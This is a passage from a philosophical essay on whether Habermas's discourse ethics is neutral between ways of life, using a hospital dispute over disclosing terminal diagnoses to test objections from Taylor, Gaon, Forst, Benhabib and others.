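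Habermas adds that the participants remain determined to deliberate and also refuse to fall back on a "mere modus vivendi", an arrangement that each side keeps only while it suits its interests. He calls this a substitute for the moral way of life they are in danger of losing. Presumably they refuse it because they want to live with others on terms that everyone can regard as right. That wish is common and attractive, but it is also a view about what sort of common life is worth having. A community that mainly wants its neighbours to leave it alone could reasonably reject it.

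After both refusals, the participants turn to what Habermas calls the "neutral" fact (the quotation marks are his) that each of them takes part in some form of life that depends on communication. Drawing on Hegel, Wilhelm von Humboldt and Mead, Habermas holds that such a life already involves recognizing one another. But he concedes that the resulting obligations do not by themselves extend beyond the family, tribe, city or nation. He therefore moves from communication in general to argument, which in his view "points beyond all particular forms of life", because its presuppositions do not in principle exclude anyone who could make a relevant contribution. By the end of the passage, the participants have in common only that they "have all already entered into the cooperative enterprise of rational discourse".

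Habermas has now appealed to two different facts. The first is that everyone, including the sons, lives by communication, but by his own account this does not justify an egalitarian morality. The second is that people have entered into rational discourse. This would justify more, but it is true only of people who have refused to bargain and have resolved to argue. The scenario explains rather well why such people would end up with something like (D), but it gives the sons no reason to become such people. Habermas assumes the two refusals and does not claim to have derived them.

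### Taylor on the goods behind the procedure

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thinks that only some idea of the good could fill this gap. In a passage that DeSouza quotes, Taylor grants that people often try to reach rational understanding, but points out that they have other aims too and asks, "Why then should I prefer rational understanding?" He answers that people who put argument first do so because of a strong evaluation, his term for judging some things to be higher or more worthy than others, whatever one happens to want. Taylor says Habermas's theory convinces modern readers because they already share a picture of human beings that gives discussion a central place.

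DeSouza suggests that people accept the rule against coercion in discussion because they are devoted to freedom, and the rule that everyone has an equal right to participate because they believe in universal justice. Taylor calls such overriding commitments "hypergoods", meaning goods by which people rank and judge their other goods.

In a reply printed with DeSouza's article, Taylor sharpens the objection by supposing, with Habermas, that a person who claims validity for a norm while shutting others out of the discussion contradicts himself. "Why should this deter me", he asks, if something much more important is at stake, such as the classless society or the final victory of orthodoxy? A revolutionary may regard consistency in argument as a minor virtue. He may also argue properly with his comrades and see no need to argue with class enemies. Taylor observes that every alternative to universalism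 recognizes some circle of people one has to reason with, and he thinks only substantive moral insights can settle how wide that circle should be.

One of Habermas's replies is that moral theory can explain how to judge a norm impartially but cannot answer the question "Why be moral?" In his view, people become sensitive to moral claims through early experiences of consideration and fairness, which teach them more than arguments could. This plausibly explains how people come to care about morality, but it does not answer Taylor's question, which was what someone must recognize as important in order to give moral claims priority.

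Habermas also denies that anyone can stay out of argument altogether. As Gaon reports, he calls the sceptic's refusal to argue an "empty gesture", because the sceptic remains bound to the assumptions of everyday communication and can escape them permanently only through schizophrenia or suicide. This may be true of someone who refuses to give or accept reasons about anything. But the sons still argue with the nurses about visiting hours and with each other about who should sleep at home. They have declined to argue about only one subject, and people can do that all their lives without becoming schizophrenic or suicidal.

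The reply that bears most directly on neutrality is that argument occurs in all cultures and that no other practice could take its place. Habermas says that it may exist only informally, without an institution of its own. Argument probably does occur in all cultures, which counts against the view that giving reasons is peculiar to Europe. Whether it has a substitute depends on what people use it for. Almost by definition, nothing else could convince people by reasons. But people have also ended conflicts by many other means, including drawing lots, consulting oracles, accepting the rulings of elders, bargaining and moving apart.

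Habermas could answer that these methods work only until someone asks why the lot or the elder should decide, and that the only options then are to give a reason or use force. This seems right, and it explains why argument has a special place among ways of settling conflicts. The woman who wanted to hear her own diagnosis has asked this kind of question, and her relatives cannot answer it by citing the custom she is questioning. But then argument is indispensable only when someone objects and the others think they owe her an answer, so a family that thinks it owes her none will see no need for argument.

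So Taylor's objection defeats the neutrality of justification that Habermas claimed, which was supposed to rest on the structure of communication alone. People who submit their norms to argument must value something that argument serves, but Taylor has not shown that they must all value the same thing. One participant may believe that God speaks through every conscience, another that she owes her neighbours an explanation, and a third that free people decide things together. A procedure that people can support for different reasons might still be neutral in a weaker sense, but some of these reasons would be stronger than others. A merchant who joins the discussion because feuds are bad for trade has no reason to continue once somebody offers him a good bargain.

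### Bernstein's democratic ethos

The American philosopher Richard Bernstein was more sympathetic to Habermas's project than Taylor was, but he too thought that procedures were not enough on their own. In *The Retrieval of the Democratic Ethos*, Bernstein (1996) argues that democratic debate depends on an ethos, a set of shared habits and attitudes. Participants have to listen to opponents, argue in good faith, and accept that they may be mistaken. Without these habits, people can follow every rule and still do no more than take turns speaking. Bernstein admired these habits in Habermas, who he said tried to learn from his critics and abandoned claims when they gave him good reasons.

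Habermas replies that the practices that support a discussion are not premises of its conclusions. A court relies on witnesses being afraid to commit perjury, but no judge cites their fear as a ground for the verdict. Similarly, a committee needs members who listen, but it can conclude that doctors should not lie to patients without arguing that listening is part of a good life.

This works well for listening. A devout man can listen for hours to people he believes to be wrong, and such patience is a virtue in many traditions. Accepting that one may be mistaken is harder to treat as outside support, because it is an attitude towards the norm in dispute. If the devout man believes that God has commanded the custom, he cannot regard the command as open to refutation without changing how he believes in it. He might still admit that he has misunderstood the command, since disputes about interpretation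 are common in religious traditions. But then he can revise his norm only for reasons accepted within his tradition, while in Habermas's procedure a reason from anyone may count.

Bernstein's objection therefore counts mainly against neutrality of demands. Habermas can accept it without admitting that the results rest on a conception of the good, but he must then give up the idea that anyone who can speak is ready to take part.

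### Gaon on the detached participant

Gaon thinks the difficulty goes deeper than the participants' habits. She points out that Habermas makes two claims about participants that are hard to combine. He says they can temporarily distance themselves from the norms of all existing forms of life, but he also insists that they bring their life histories, needs, traditions and memberships with them, since otherwise they would have nothing to discuss.

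Gaon argues that this creates a dilemma for Habermas. If the participants leave their ways of life behind, they become abstract subjects like Kant's, and real discussion offers little more than solitary reflection. If they remain the people they are, they are partial, and he can no longer claim that the procedure yields impartial norms. In her view, he cannot avoid the dilemma by setting the particulars aside until people apply the norm to a case, because he expects a judge who applies norms to be impartial too. She concludes that he must either accept relativism or rely on a subject who transcends history, gender, race and class.

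The dilemma is probably too sharp, because people can be attached to something and still judge fairly about it. A mother on a school committee knows that she wants the new rule to suit her own child. She can say so, let others correct for it, and agree to a rule that suits her child less well, all without becoming an abstract subject. Nor does each person have to be impartial before the meeting begins, since partial people on opposing sides may produce a fairer result together than any of them would alone. This was much of Habermas's reason for preferring discussion to Kant's test.

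But the mother can do this because she remains a mother whatever the committee decides about the rule. The sons' custom is closer to who they are, because for them a good son is one who does not ask. In a passage Gaon quotes, Habermas acknowledges that moral discussion requires "distancing oneself from the contexts of life with which one's identity is inextricably woven". How hard this is depends on what a person's identity consists of, and it is easy for someone who takes pride in an open mind. Gaon has not proved that Habermas needs a metaphysical subject, but she gives good reason to think that neutrality of demands fails, because those most attached to a norm must step back furthest, and they are often the people it affects most.

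### Is the readiness to argue a sign of progress?

Habermas can also explain why people should accept this drawback by saying that those who learn to question their norms have matured. Gaon thinks he has to say this, and she cites as evidence his use of the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral development as a series of stages. People at the conventional stages judge by their group's expectations, which they come to judge by general principles at the postconventional stages. Habermas recognized the main features of discourse ethics in the most advanced form of postconventional judgement. He also hoped to explain the deeper structural differences between moralities as differences in stage of development.

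The sons would then be at an earlier stage, as well as having a different custom. If the committee justified its invitation this way, it would be telling the sons that people who question their customs have grown up and that they have not, which is hard to describe as neutral about how to live.

Several critics have made the same complaint about Habermas's account of whole societies. Habermas thinks that Western societies have learned something by separating questions of science, morality and art, which earlier worldviews did not keep apart. According to DeSouza, Taylor calls this an "acultural" theory of modernity, because it treats the change as a growth in reason that any culture might undergo. On a "cultural" theory, the modern West is one new culture among others, with its own picture of persons and the good. Taylor thinks that people who accept this can still judge other cultures' practices.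 For example, they can try to understand what lay behind Aztec human sacrifice and still be glad that it has stopped.

The American philosopher Amy Allen centred her criticism on the idea of progress in *The End of Progress* (2016). She keeps the hope that people can make the world more just, but rejects the belief that European modernity is already the outcome of a historical learning process. She argues that people who use this belief to justify their norms have judged other societies less advanced than their own before any conversation with them begins. In her view, people can hold firmly to equal respect while admitting that their reasons for it belong to a particular history.

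The Argentinian-Mexican philosopher Enrique Dussel argued from the experience of colonized peoples. In lectures in Frankfurt in 1992, he objected that Habermas traced modern subjectivity to the Reformation, the Enlightenment and the French Revolution but left out the conquest of the Americas. With the conquest left out, Europeans could see their modernity as their own achievement and its spread as a benefit to others. Sørensen (2010), in *Dussel's Critique of Discourse Ethics as Critique of Ideology*, examines a related charge that discourse ethics reflects life in the rich centre of the world economy. Dussel quotes an early passage in which Habermas says that alienation in developed countries no longer takes the obvious economic form of misery. It still takes that form at the periphery of the world economy. Dussel thinks philosophers who seldom meet hunger will tend to treat ethics as a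 matter of valid procedure and neglect what people need to stay alive.

Sørensen rightly notes that where a theory comes from does not settle whether it is valid. Algebra owes much to ninth-century Baghdad but works just as well elsewhere. He also thinks the charge of ignoring material needs fits Apel better than Habermas, since Habermas's (U) makes the consequences for everyone affected part of the test. But Dussel also argues, without relying on origins, that people must listen to someone before they can assess her claims, and that they listen properly only if they already respect her as a person. If that is right, she needs a kind of recognition that the discussion itself cannot give her, because nobody will take up her arguments without it.

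Dana questions the history that Habermas takes from Max Weber, whose thesis of disenchantment is that religious and metaphysical worldviews have lost their hold. Dana replies that the average African does not see the world this way, and that in African metaphysics events can have their ultimate explanation in a supernatural realm. The claim about the "average African" is too broad to be strong evidence, but the objection does not depend on it, because people anywhere who still hold such a view are not in the situation from which Habermas's scenario starts. Dana adds that other cultures have had their own rationalization processes. This counts against ranking Europe first, but it also gives Habermas some support, because it suggests that people in more than one place came to examine their beliefs critically.

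Habermas supported (U) with a derivation and a theory of modernization. Since the derivation failed, his justification depends on that history, and Allen's objection applies to the justification as well. If he keeps the claim that modern societies have learned to judge better, his argument for the procedure favours one way of life and loses neutrality of justification. If he drops the claim, he can still offer the procedure to people who want it, but he cannot give others a reason to want it.

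### The sons' refusal

The sons have given a reason for staying away, that the debate would wrong their father, but this does not commit them to debating the custom. The committee could try to show them that by giving a reason they are already arguing, but they are arguing only about whether to hold the debate. If the committee replied that every objection to the meeting counts as a contribution to it, that would only give the sons a reason to keep their objections to themselves.

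Yet the committee cannot become neutral by calling off the meeting. If nobody may discuss the custom, it stays in force, even for the woman who wanted to hear her own diagnosis. The sons' refusal to discuss it protects their father, but it also silences her. Whatever the committee does, one of the families will find its way of life harder to keep up, so the committee cannot be neutral in its effects.

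The committee can still choose what to tell the sons. It should not tell them that an examined custom is better than an unexamined one, because that is the point in dispute. It could say that another patient has complained, that the rule will bind her as well as them, and that someone has to answer her. This appeals to what they owe her, without praising a life of questioning. The sons may accept it if their own tradition teaches them to hear a neighbour's complaint. If they believe she has no standing to complain, the committee will have to contradict them, and its justification will then conflict with part of how they live.

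The committee can also ask less of the sons. It needs a rule for doctors, and it can discuss that rule without asking whether the sons are right to be silent with their father. The sons could send a relative or write a letter, and the committee could meet where no patient will overhear. Some demand remains, because under (U) the participants must weigh how the rule affects each person's values, and the sons' representative would have to explain the custom to strangers who may question it. But this is a much smaller demand than having the sons defend the custom themselves.

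According to DeSouza, Taylor hopes instead for a consensus on basic human protections in which each culture supports the same norms from within its own outlook. Taylor's example is a Buddhist reform movement in Thailand that tries to reconcile the language of rights with loving kindness and compassion. At the hospital, both communities might accept, without having to treat their own customs as hypotheses, that a doctor must not lie to a patient who asks directly whether he is dying. The first would value the honesty, and the second might think that a father who asks has released his sons from their silence.

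Habermas would not think this enough to make the rule valid, because the two communities would have checked it separately and for different reasons. One advantage of his standard is that the woman could use it to challenge a rule that suited the leaders of both communities and wronged her. The sons, however, could keep such a rule without betraying their father. To persuade them that it was second best, Habermas would need an argument for refusing a modus vivendi, but his scenario only assumes that refusal.

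## Separating moral questions from questions about the good life

If the committee discusses only what doctors should do, and leaves aside what a son owes his dying father, it is being tactful, but it is also deciding which questions the procedure covers. Habermas expects universal agreement only on moral questions, so someone has to decide which questions are moral, and the two communities may classify them differently.

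### Habermas's test and the priority of moral answers

For Habermas, people ask a moral question when they look for a rule that is equally in everyone's interest. In *A Genealogical Analysis of the Cognitive Content of Morality*, he describes ethical reflection as reasoning that people can do well or badly, so ethical questions are not mere matters of taste. A woman who wonders whether to give up her work to nurse her mother has to interpret the life she has led and the traditions she grew up in, and she may deceive herself about what she cares for. But her answer has only what Habermas calls conditional validity, because it depends on her history.

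Habermas insists that the priority of moral norms is absolute. He rejects a weaker version, on which obligations usually outrank other concerns but sometimes give way to them, because justice would then be one value among others and would weigh more with some people than with others. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, he holds that only a duty can override a duty and only a right can override a right. He also thinks that neutrality requires this strict priority. Without it, a plural society could treat its groups equally only by standards drawn from a shared idea of the good, which they rarely have. In the 2019 lecture Habermas applied the same thought to constitutions. He said that the preamble may recall a people's shared history, but the articles must not give constitutional rank to their religion or ethnicity.

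Much therefore depends on whether disclosure is classed as a moral or an ethical question. If it is moral, the second community must give up its custom whenever a valid norm conflicts with it, however much the custom means to its members. If it is ethical, each community may answer for itself, and the woman who wants to hear her own diagnosis can only try to change her relatives' minds about how to live. The classification also came to matter more over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the moral domain at first included all the norms and values that guide action, but by the 1990s Habermas had reduced it to a few thin, universal and very stringent norms.

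In "Morality and Ethical Life" Habermas wrote that a procedural ethics picks out, from the mass of practical issues, "precisely those that lend themselves to rational debate". But if moral questions are the ones that people could settle by reasons, then whenever they fail to settle one, somebody can say that it was never a moral question. No failure to agree would then count against the promise of universal agreement. Habermas can answer that a moral question has a right answer even if nobody has found it yet. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't help people in the middle of an argument tell a hard moral question from an ethical one.

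### Interests described in the language of values

The best-known objection is that nobody can answer the moral question without already taking a position on the ethical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes versions of it to Benhabib, McCarthy, Kettner and Hilary Putnam.

Suppose the committee agrees on all the medical facts and predicts that, if doctors follow the rule of direct disclosure, a certain patient will know for three weeks that he is dying. Members of the first community count this as a benefit, because he can settle his affairs and say goodbye, while members of the second count it as a harm, because he will spend those weeks in dread that his family could have spared him. (U) requires them to consider how the rule affects his interests, but this cannot settle the matter, because they disagree about what his interests are.

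McCarthy concluded in *Ideals and Illusions* (1991) that people cannot agree on what is just without some agreement on what is good, because they understand their needs through the values of their culture. In *Legitimacy and Diversity* (1996), he noted that in democratic practice "disagreement is the rule and unanimity is in short supply", but he still held that the discourse approach could survive with adjustments.

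Nearly everyone accepts the norm that one should not be cruel, but Putnam pointed out that "cruel" both describes an act and condemns it, and that people who lack a feeling for what makes an act cruel cannot apply the word correctly. He imagined a father who torments his child by teasing and insists that the tears are not serious. If everyone around him were equally obtuse, they could follow all the rules of discussion and still find nothing wrong with his conduct. The hospital has a similar problem with the norm that doctors must not abandon the dying, because both communities would accept it but each would accuse the other of breaking it.

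Benhabib's concern is who decides which questions count as moral. She argued that by restricting morality to questions of justice, theorists made women's experience a private matter. If nursing the sick counts only as part of how a family chooses to live, the daughters who do all the nursing may be unhappy, but nobody has wronged them. This is a serious objection to any philosopher who sorts the topics in advance, but it is less damaging to the discussion itself, because Alexy's rules allow a daughter to introduce any assertion, including that the arrangement is unjust.

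Kettner objects to the whole classification. He says that Habermas established it by "terminological fiat" and that it gives no insight into how practical reason works. If he is right, someone who draws the line elsewhere is only declining to use Habermas's vocabulary, not making a mistake.

Habermas allows values into moral discussion, since (U) mentions them, but he holds that their role changes there. A participant's ethical reasons stop counting as his personal motives and become contributions to a common inquiry. So when a member of the second community says that he would be horrified to hear a doctor tell his father the truth, the others should take this as information about how the rule would affect people like him. Habermas also expects participants to revise their descriptions of themselves and their interests if need be. The two communities might realize that they both fear a patient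 being left alone with the news, and agree that doctors should deliver it only when someone close to the patient is in the room.

This reply works when people find a description that dissolves their conflict, as they sometimes do. When they don't, they still have to judge whether three weeks of dread are worse than a missed farewell, and more information about each side's values will not settle that. The demand that they revise their self-descriptions raises a further problem. Habermas defines ethical questions as questions about who we are and want to be, so people who reconsider how they describe themselves are answering an ethical question in the middle of a moral discussion. The critics have shown, fairly convincingly, that people often cannot finish answering a moral question without working on an ethical one, though they have not shown that the two questions are the same.

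### The good within the right

The German philosopher Martin Seel thinks a theory of morality has to start from some account of the good. On his view, morality protects people's chances of living well, so we need to know what living well requires. The account can be formal, meaning it describes the conditions any good life needs without recommending one life over another. Habermas quotes the claim that this formal concept of the good is "the material kernel of a universalistic morality".

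Habermas objects that participants would then have to know what is equally good for all before they deliberated, or borrow the answer from a philosopher, and no observer can determine what another person should regard as good. He also sees a dilemma in basing universal solidarity on a common good. If the conception has enough content to guide people, it is paternalistic, and if it abstracts from every local context, it is no longer a conception of the good. The hospital case supports him. Suppose someone listed the conditions for any good life. If the list included knowledge of one's own situation, it would decide the dispute in the first community's favor before the meeting started. If it left that out, it would not help the participants settle the question of disclosure.

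Habermas also has an argument about motives. Seel holds that anyone who wants a good life has good reason to accept moral conditions of some sort, although he grants that a life can be good without staying within moral limits. Habermas replies that a person who accepts morality because it improves his life will keep checking whether it still does. He will then treat "you must not" as advice, and moral obligations will lose their unconditional force.

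Yet Habermas himself writes of a link between the good and the right. In 1988 he said that we could learn something from discourse ethics about "the hidden link between justice and the common good". Philosophers had traditionally separated the two into an ethics of duty and an ethics of the good. He thought discussion brings them together, because agreement requires that each person is free to say no and overcomes a self-centred view. Later, in *A Genealogical Analysis of the Cognitive Content of Morality*, he wrote of a "remnant of the good at the core of the right". He took it as a reminder that moral consciousness depends on a particular self-understanding, that of persons who recognize that they belong to the moral community.

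Habermas thought these phrases left his distinction between morality and ethics unchanged. By the good he meant only the form of belonging to a community, one that excludes nobody. He again took a negative approach, arguing that we can know how people suffer when they lose such belonging without committing ourselves to a positive description of a good life.

Habermas's concession is probably larger than he allowed. Saying that people are damaged when others refuse them recognition seems to differ little from saying that every good life needs recognition, and Seel could put the second statement on his list. "Self-understanding" is also Habermas's own word for the subject of ethical questions. If moral consciousness depends on a self-understanding, and if people could understand themselves otherwise, for instance as members of a lineage first and of humanity a distant second, then morality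 rests on an answer to an ethical question. Habermas came close to saying this in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), a short book on genetic engineering. He held there that the judgement that we should go on living morally at all is an ethical one, which belongs to how human beings understand themselves as a species. He could still call this answer universal because it concerns the whole species, but he could no longer say that the procedure doesn't depend on any answer to an ethical question.

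### Abortion

In the essay collection *Justification and Application* (English edition 1993), Habermas suggested that abortion might turn out to be an ethical question rather than a moral one. Both sides of the debate seemed to him to have good arguments, perhaps equally good ones. While people treat abortion as a moral question, they have to assume that reasons will eventually settle it. But he thought this might never happen, because people may be unable to describe abortion without also describing who they are and what they live for. In that case the question is ethical, and people will answer it differently according to their traditions and ideals. A more general moral question remains about how people with such different convictions can live together with equal rights and without damage to their ways of life.

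This proposal requires one side to give up much more than the other. Someone who regards abortion as a decision about her own life can easily accept it, since it gives her most of what she wanted. Someone who believes that abortion kills a person with a right to live cannot accept it, because to her few moral questions are clearer. People who tell her that this conviction expresses her ideal of life are rejecting it, even if they think they are only classifying it.

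Treating abortion as a moral question doesn't make the procedure neutral either. Under (U) a norm must be acceptable to all concerned, so participants have to know whether the fetus is one of them. A permissive norm will be very hard to justify if it is, and a prohibition will be very hard to justify if it isn't. Participants cannot use the procedure to find out, because they need the answer before they can start. They also cannot exclude the fetus merely because it cannot speak, since Habermas lets others argue on behalf of newborns, who cannot speak.

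It is also doubtful that a question is ethical whenever people's identities are bound up with it. Slaveholders in the American South described slavery in terms of their honour, religion and way of life, and the dispute went on for generations, but that did not make slavery an ethical question that each region could answer for itself. Habermas would point out that the slaves had no say, and that the slaveholders' reasons would not have survived a discussion that included them. That is surely right, but it means that we find out what kind of question we face by asking whom a practice affects and what can be said to them, and we learn little from how deeply its defenders care about it.

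Georgia Warnke, an American philosopher who works on interpretation, thinks that both labels misdescribe the debate. In *Legitimate Differences*, Warnke (1999) discusses abortion and other American controversies, such as affirmative action and surrogate mothering. She argues that Americans on both sides believe in the same moral principles, life and liberty, but disagree about what they mean, much as readers who all admire a novel may understand it differently. According to Faucette (2000), in *So is There a Place for Morality*, Warnke hopes that people who see their own view as an interpretation can admit that it does not capture everything, that other interpretations may be valid too, and that they could learn from them. Lawmakers would then try to accommodate the legitimate interpretations instead of looking for the single correct one.

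There is some evidence that this describes many people's views. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin pointed out that many opponents of abortion would allow it after rape, which makes little sense if they believe that a fetus has the same right to life as a child. He inferred that they and their opponents both hold human life sacred but disagree about how to respect it. His argument does not apply to people who allow no such exception, with whom agreement is hardest.

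Faucette, who defends Habermas, replies that some debates force us to agree on what is right, because the consequences are too serious for us to stay undecided. Readers never have to choose between two interpretations of a novel, but a legislature has to permit or forbid abortion at a given stage of pregnancy. A law that permits abortion and lets each woman follow her conscience gives one side what it asked for and overrules the other, even if legislators say it accommodates both. Warnke's approach is more useful for the parts of the dispute where people can act on different views without defeating one another, such as whether a doctor who objects must perform the operation herself.

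### Forst's criterion

The Stanford Encyclopedia names Rainer Forst, whom Habermas taught in Frankfurt, as one of the few people who defend the distinction between moral and ethical questions. Forst defends it by giving up the idea that the two have different subjects and asking instead what kind of reason a person needs when demanding something of others.

Forst's *The Right to Justification* (2012) uses two criteria, reciprocity and generality. Reciprocity means that I may not claim something that I refuse to others, or assume that they share my values or my view of their interests. Generality means that everyone affected must be able to share my reasons. A man's own religious fast is an ethical matter, and he can explain it in whatever terms he likes. If he wants the town to close its restaurants during the fast, that is a moral matter, and he needs reasons that meet both criteria, which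 his faith alone will not supply.

So nobody has to sort the questions before the discussion begins. Participants find out which of their convictions can support a binding norm by trying to justify them to the people whom the norm would bind. This seems a good answer to Kettner, because it bases the line on people's practice of making demands on one another rather than on a definition. It also explains the case of slavery, since slaveholders had no reason for slavery that the slaves could share, however much their way of life meant to them. Forst answers McCarthy less well, because two people may each have a reason that passes both tests and still disagree about which is weightier, often because they value different things.

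Abortion remains difficult for the narrower reason that Forst's criteria apply once people know to whom they owe a justification, and in this dispute they do not know. Forst describes human beings as creatures who can give and ask for justifications, and a fetus can do neither. If we owe reasons only to those who can ask for them, the dispute is decided against opponents of abortion. If others may ask on behalf of beings that cannot, we still have to decide which beings they may ask for.

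He writes that his theory rests on a moral principle, that every person has a right to justification, and not on a "neutral" foundation. He thinks that people have appealed to this right, in many different vocabularies, whenever they protested against arbitrary rule, and that it is therefore more than a philosopher's invention. In effect he claims neutrality of justification in the sense considered earlier, because his premise is moral but does not describe a good life. The claim holds for people whose disagreements about the good do not extend to that premise. As with Benhabib's premises, it is hard to defend when a way of life includes a view about who may demand reasons from whom.

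### Whose question is disclosure?

Suppose first that the woman from the second community has an uncle like the niece's, who wants the doctors to tell the family and let the family decide. He partly satisfies reciprocity, since he would want the same when he falls ill and so claims nothing for himself that he refuses her. But his reason is that sparing the sick the news is kind, and she disagrees. She can ask why his idea of kindness should govern her illness. He could reply that he is her elder, but that is a reason only for people who already accept the authority of elders.

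The first community has the same problem with the father whose sons are keeping the news from him. A doctor who insists on telling him because she believes it is better to die knowing the truth is also imposing a view of the good life. If the father does not want to know, she cannot give him a reason that he must accept.

Once the committee has set both reasons aside, it can still agree that doctors must not withhold a diagnosis from a patient who asks for it, or force it on one who has made clear that he does not want it. Disclosure is then a right that patients hold against doctors, and against relatives who would silence the doctors. How a family shares the news, who bears it and what they say at the bedside are still part of the family's way of life. Forst's criterion divides the topic in a way that both communities could follow without agreeing on the best way to die.

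The division is harder to apply to a patient who has said nothing. The father has never asked, and if a doctor asked whether he wanted to hear bad news, he would more or less learn that there was some. The hospital could ask all patients on admission, before there is anything to hide. This would help with many families, but the sons might say that their father trusts them to deal with such things and should not have to state his trust on a form.

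They would have noticed a real change. Under the new norm the patient has authority over the information, and the family has it only as long as he allows. The second community believed that a fatal illness happens to a family and that the family decides together. Forst has a strong reply. He argues that the family cannot decide together if one member objects, and that those who overrule the woman are deciding for her. But this is a moral argument for one side, and accepting it changes the custom. The sons may still sit with their father and talk of other things, but they now do so with a permission he could withdraw, rather than because it is their duty. The second community might accept this change for the woman's sake if its members understood what it is like for her to lie in the ward while everyone else knows, and if that mattered to them.

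## Taking the other person's perspective: empathy and concern

Members of the second community would have to work out what the woman is going through and also care about it. Anyone can decide to take her perspective by asking her questions, picturing the evenings when her visitors change the subject, and checking with her whether they have it right. But they can't decide to care in the same way. They either feel concern for her or they don't, often before they have heard any argument, so "passive concern" is a reasonable name for it.

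*The Disambiguation of “Empathy”*, a chapter on teaching ethics to professionals, notes that in everyday English "empathy" suggests both imagining another person's suffering and being touched by it, though some writers use it only for skill in understanding someone else's point of view. Whether discourse ethics needs the skill or the feeling matters a great deal for its neutrality, because people who live very differently can more easily share a skill than be moved by the same things.

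### From Mead's game to Habermas's discussion

Nobody can apply (U) without taking other people's perspectives. To judge whether all could accept a norm for good reasons, a participant has to understand why the others want what they want. Polling them on whether they accept the norm's effects on them would not be enough.

Habermas took this idea from George Herbert Mead, who thought that people acquire a self only by learning to see themselves as others see them. A small child plays at being a shopkeeper and then a customer, one role at a time. An older child playing baseball has to keep in mind what every player on the team expects of him. Mead called this organized set of expectations the "generalized other". Kögler (2026), in *An Ethic of Empathy*, describes the change as a step from being immersed in a role to following rules under which the roles are interchangeable. Ideal role-taking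 extends this perspective-taking to everyone a decision affects.

Kohlberg built this exercise into his stages of moral development. He presented people with moral dilemmas and classified their reasons rather than their verdicts. In the most famous dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug that the druggist has overpriced. Kohlberg compared reasoning at the highest stage to musical chairs. You sit in each person's place and keep only the claims you would still make if you didn't know which place would be yours. A druggist who imagines being the wife can no longer insist on his price, but the wife can imagine being the druggist and still maintain her claim to life.

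In Kohlberg's exercise, one person imagines being in everyone's position, as the two doctors did when they tested their rules alone and each imagined a patient like himself or herself. Habermas has the others speak for themselves and reply. In his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), Thomas McCarthy says that models of ideal role-taking tend to be "insufficiently cognitive", and that Habermas's public version corrects this by building empathy into the procedure.

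This helps a good deal because the committee doesn't have to guess what the woman would say. She can say it herself and correct anyone who gets it wrong. But her listeners still have to understand her, and the procedure doesn't ensure that they will.

### Why Habermas wanted empathy and distrusted it

In "Morality and Ethical Life" Habermas wrote that without empathic sensitivity "by everyone to everyone else, no solution deserving universal consent will result". He also wrote there that our moral intuitions guide us in being considerate when others are extremely vulnerable, and he credited philosophers of compassion, including Schopenhauer, with seeing this. He paired justice with solidarity, which requires "empathy and concern for the well-being of one's neighbor". The American philosopher William Frankena had treated justice and beneficence as separate principles, but Habermas traced justice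 and solidarity to the same vulnerability.

Habermas sounds much warier of empathy in "Justice and Solidarity", an essay on Kohlberg's highest stage from about the same time. Iser, in *Habermas on Virtue*, quotes his complaint that Kohlberg's account lets "empathy, that is, the intuitive understanding" of others overwhelm the discussion. Iser explains that if people agree because they feel alike, they never have to give reasons, and anyone who feels differently has no argument to answer. Suppose the sons did come to the hospital's meeting and spoke about their father so movingly that the committee adopted their custom. If the next patient wanted to hear her own diagnosis and asked the reason for the custom, the members could tell her only that the sons had moved them. Habermas concluded that as norms become more abstract, people can take one another's perspectives through understanding alone,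 without emotional capacities such as empathy.

Experimental evidence supports his worry. In 1995 the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues told students about Sheri, a gravely ill girl on a waiting list for treatment, and let them move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of the students told to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those told to imagine how she felt. The students did not hear the other children's names or stories, and those who felt most for Sheri were the most willing to put her ahead of them.

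Habermas had an older reason for distrusting feeling as a guide. In *The Normative Individuality of the Other*, Honneth (2026) reconstructs a disagreement that Habermas and his teacher Adorno never argued out in person. Adorno believed that people's needs and emotions determine how they see the world, so that fear, for instance, leads them to see things as objects to master. Habermas objected that if a feeling merely causes the world to look a certain way, we cannot tell from the feeling whether we are seeing well or badly. The students' pity for Sheri gave them an accurate view of her but misled them about the waiting list, and they could discover that only by thinking about the other children.

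This shows only that empathy can't settle a dispute, not that people could manage without it. Habermas kept a place for empathy in his 1998 account of (U), where perspective-taking requires "not just empathy for, but also interpretive intervention into" how the participants understand themselves. On the most plausible reading of these passages, empathy gives participants access to one another's situations, and reasons then settle the dispute. If so, the procedure still depends on empathy, because people can't weigh what they have no access to.

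### Whose perspective?

The American psychologist Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, thought his stages left out a way of thinking about morality. In *In a Different Voice* (1982) she compared the answers that two eleven-year-olds gave about Heinz. Jake said Heinz should steal the drug, because a life is worth more than money. Amy wondered whether Heinz could borrow the money or talk to the druggist, and what would become of his wife if he went to prison. Kohlberg's method placed Amy about a stage below Jake. Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question, about how these people could avoid hurting or abandoning one another. She called this a perspective of care, as distinct from justice.

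Gilligan heard this perspective more often from girls. Meehan (1990) explains in *Justice and the good life* that Gilligan traced this to early childhood: children who form their sense of self around attachment become attentive to care, and those who form it around separation become attentive to fairness. The claim about the sexes has turned out to be weak. Sara Jaffee and Janet Shibley Hyde pooled more than a hundred studies in 2000 and found only small differences. But Gilligan's objection to Kohlberg requires only that some people reason like Amy and that they are not reasoning badly.

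*Theories of memory and a modified approach to discourse ethics* (Russo, 2006) describes a related criticism by Gilligan and John Michael Murphy. Reviewing studies that used Kohlberg's stages, they concluded that more than half of American adults never reach the level at which people judge norms by principles, and that some who do reach it seem to slip back later. They suspected that those who seemed to slip back had made progress, having learned that a principle looks different once you have to live by it. Habermas replied that Gilligan and Murphy had confused justifying a norm with applying it. His reply may fit Amy, who might well agree that life matters more than property and only be asking what Heinz should do about it. It is less convincing when people need to know the details before they can say what the norm should be, as the hospital's committee does.

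Benhabib turned Gilligan's findings into an argument about role-taking. I can see another person as a "generalized other", a rational being with the same rights and duties as me, or as a "concrete other", an individual with her own history, needs and feelings. Benhabib argued that I can't change places with someone I know only as a generalized other. To find out whether I could accept a rule in her position, I have to know her position, including what she hopes for and dreads. If I know only that she is a person with rights, I will fill in the rest from my own life.

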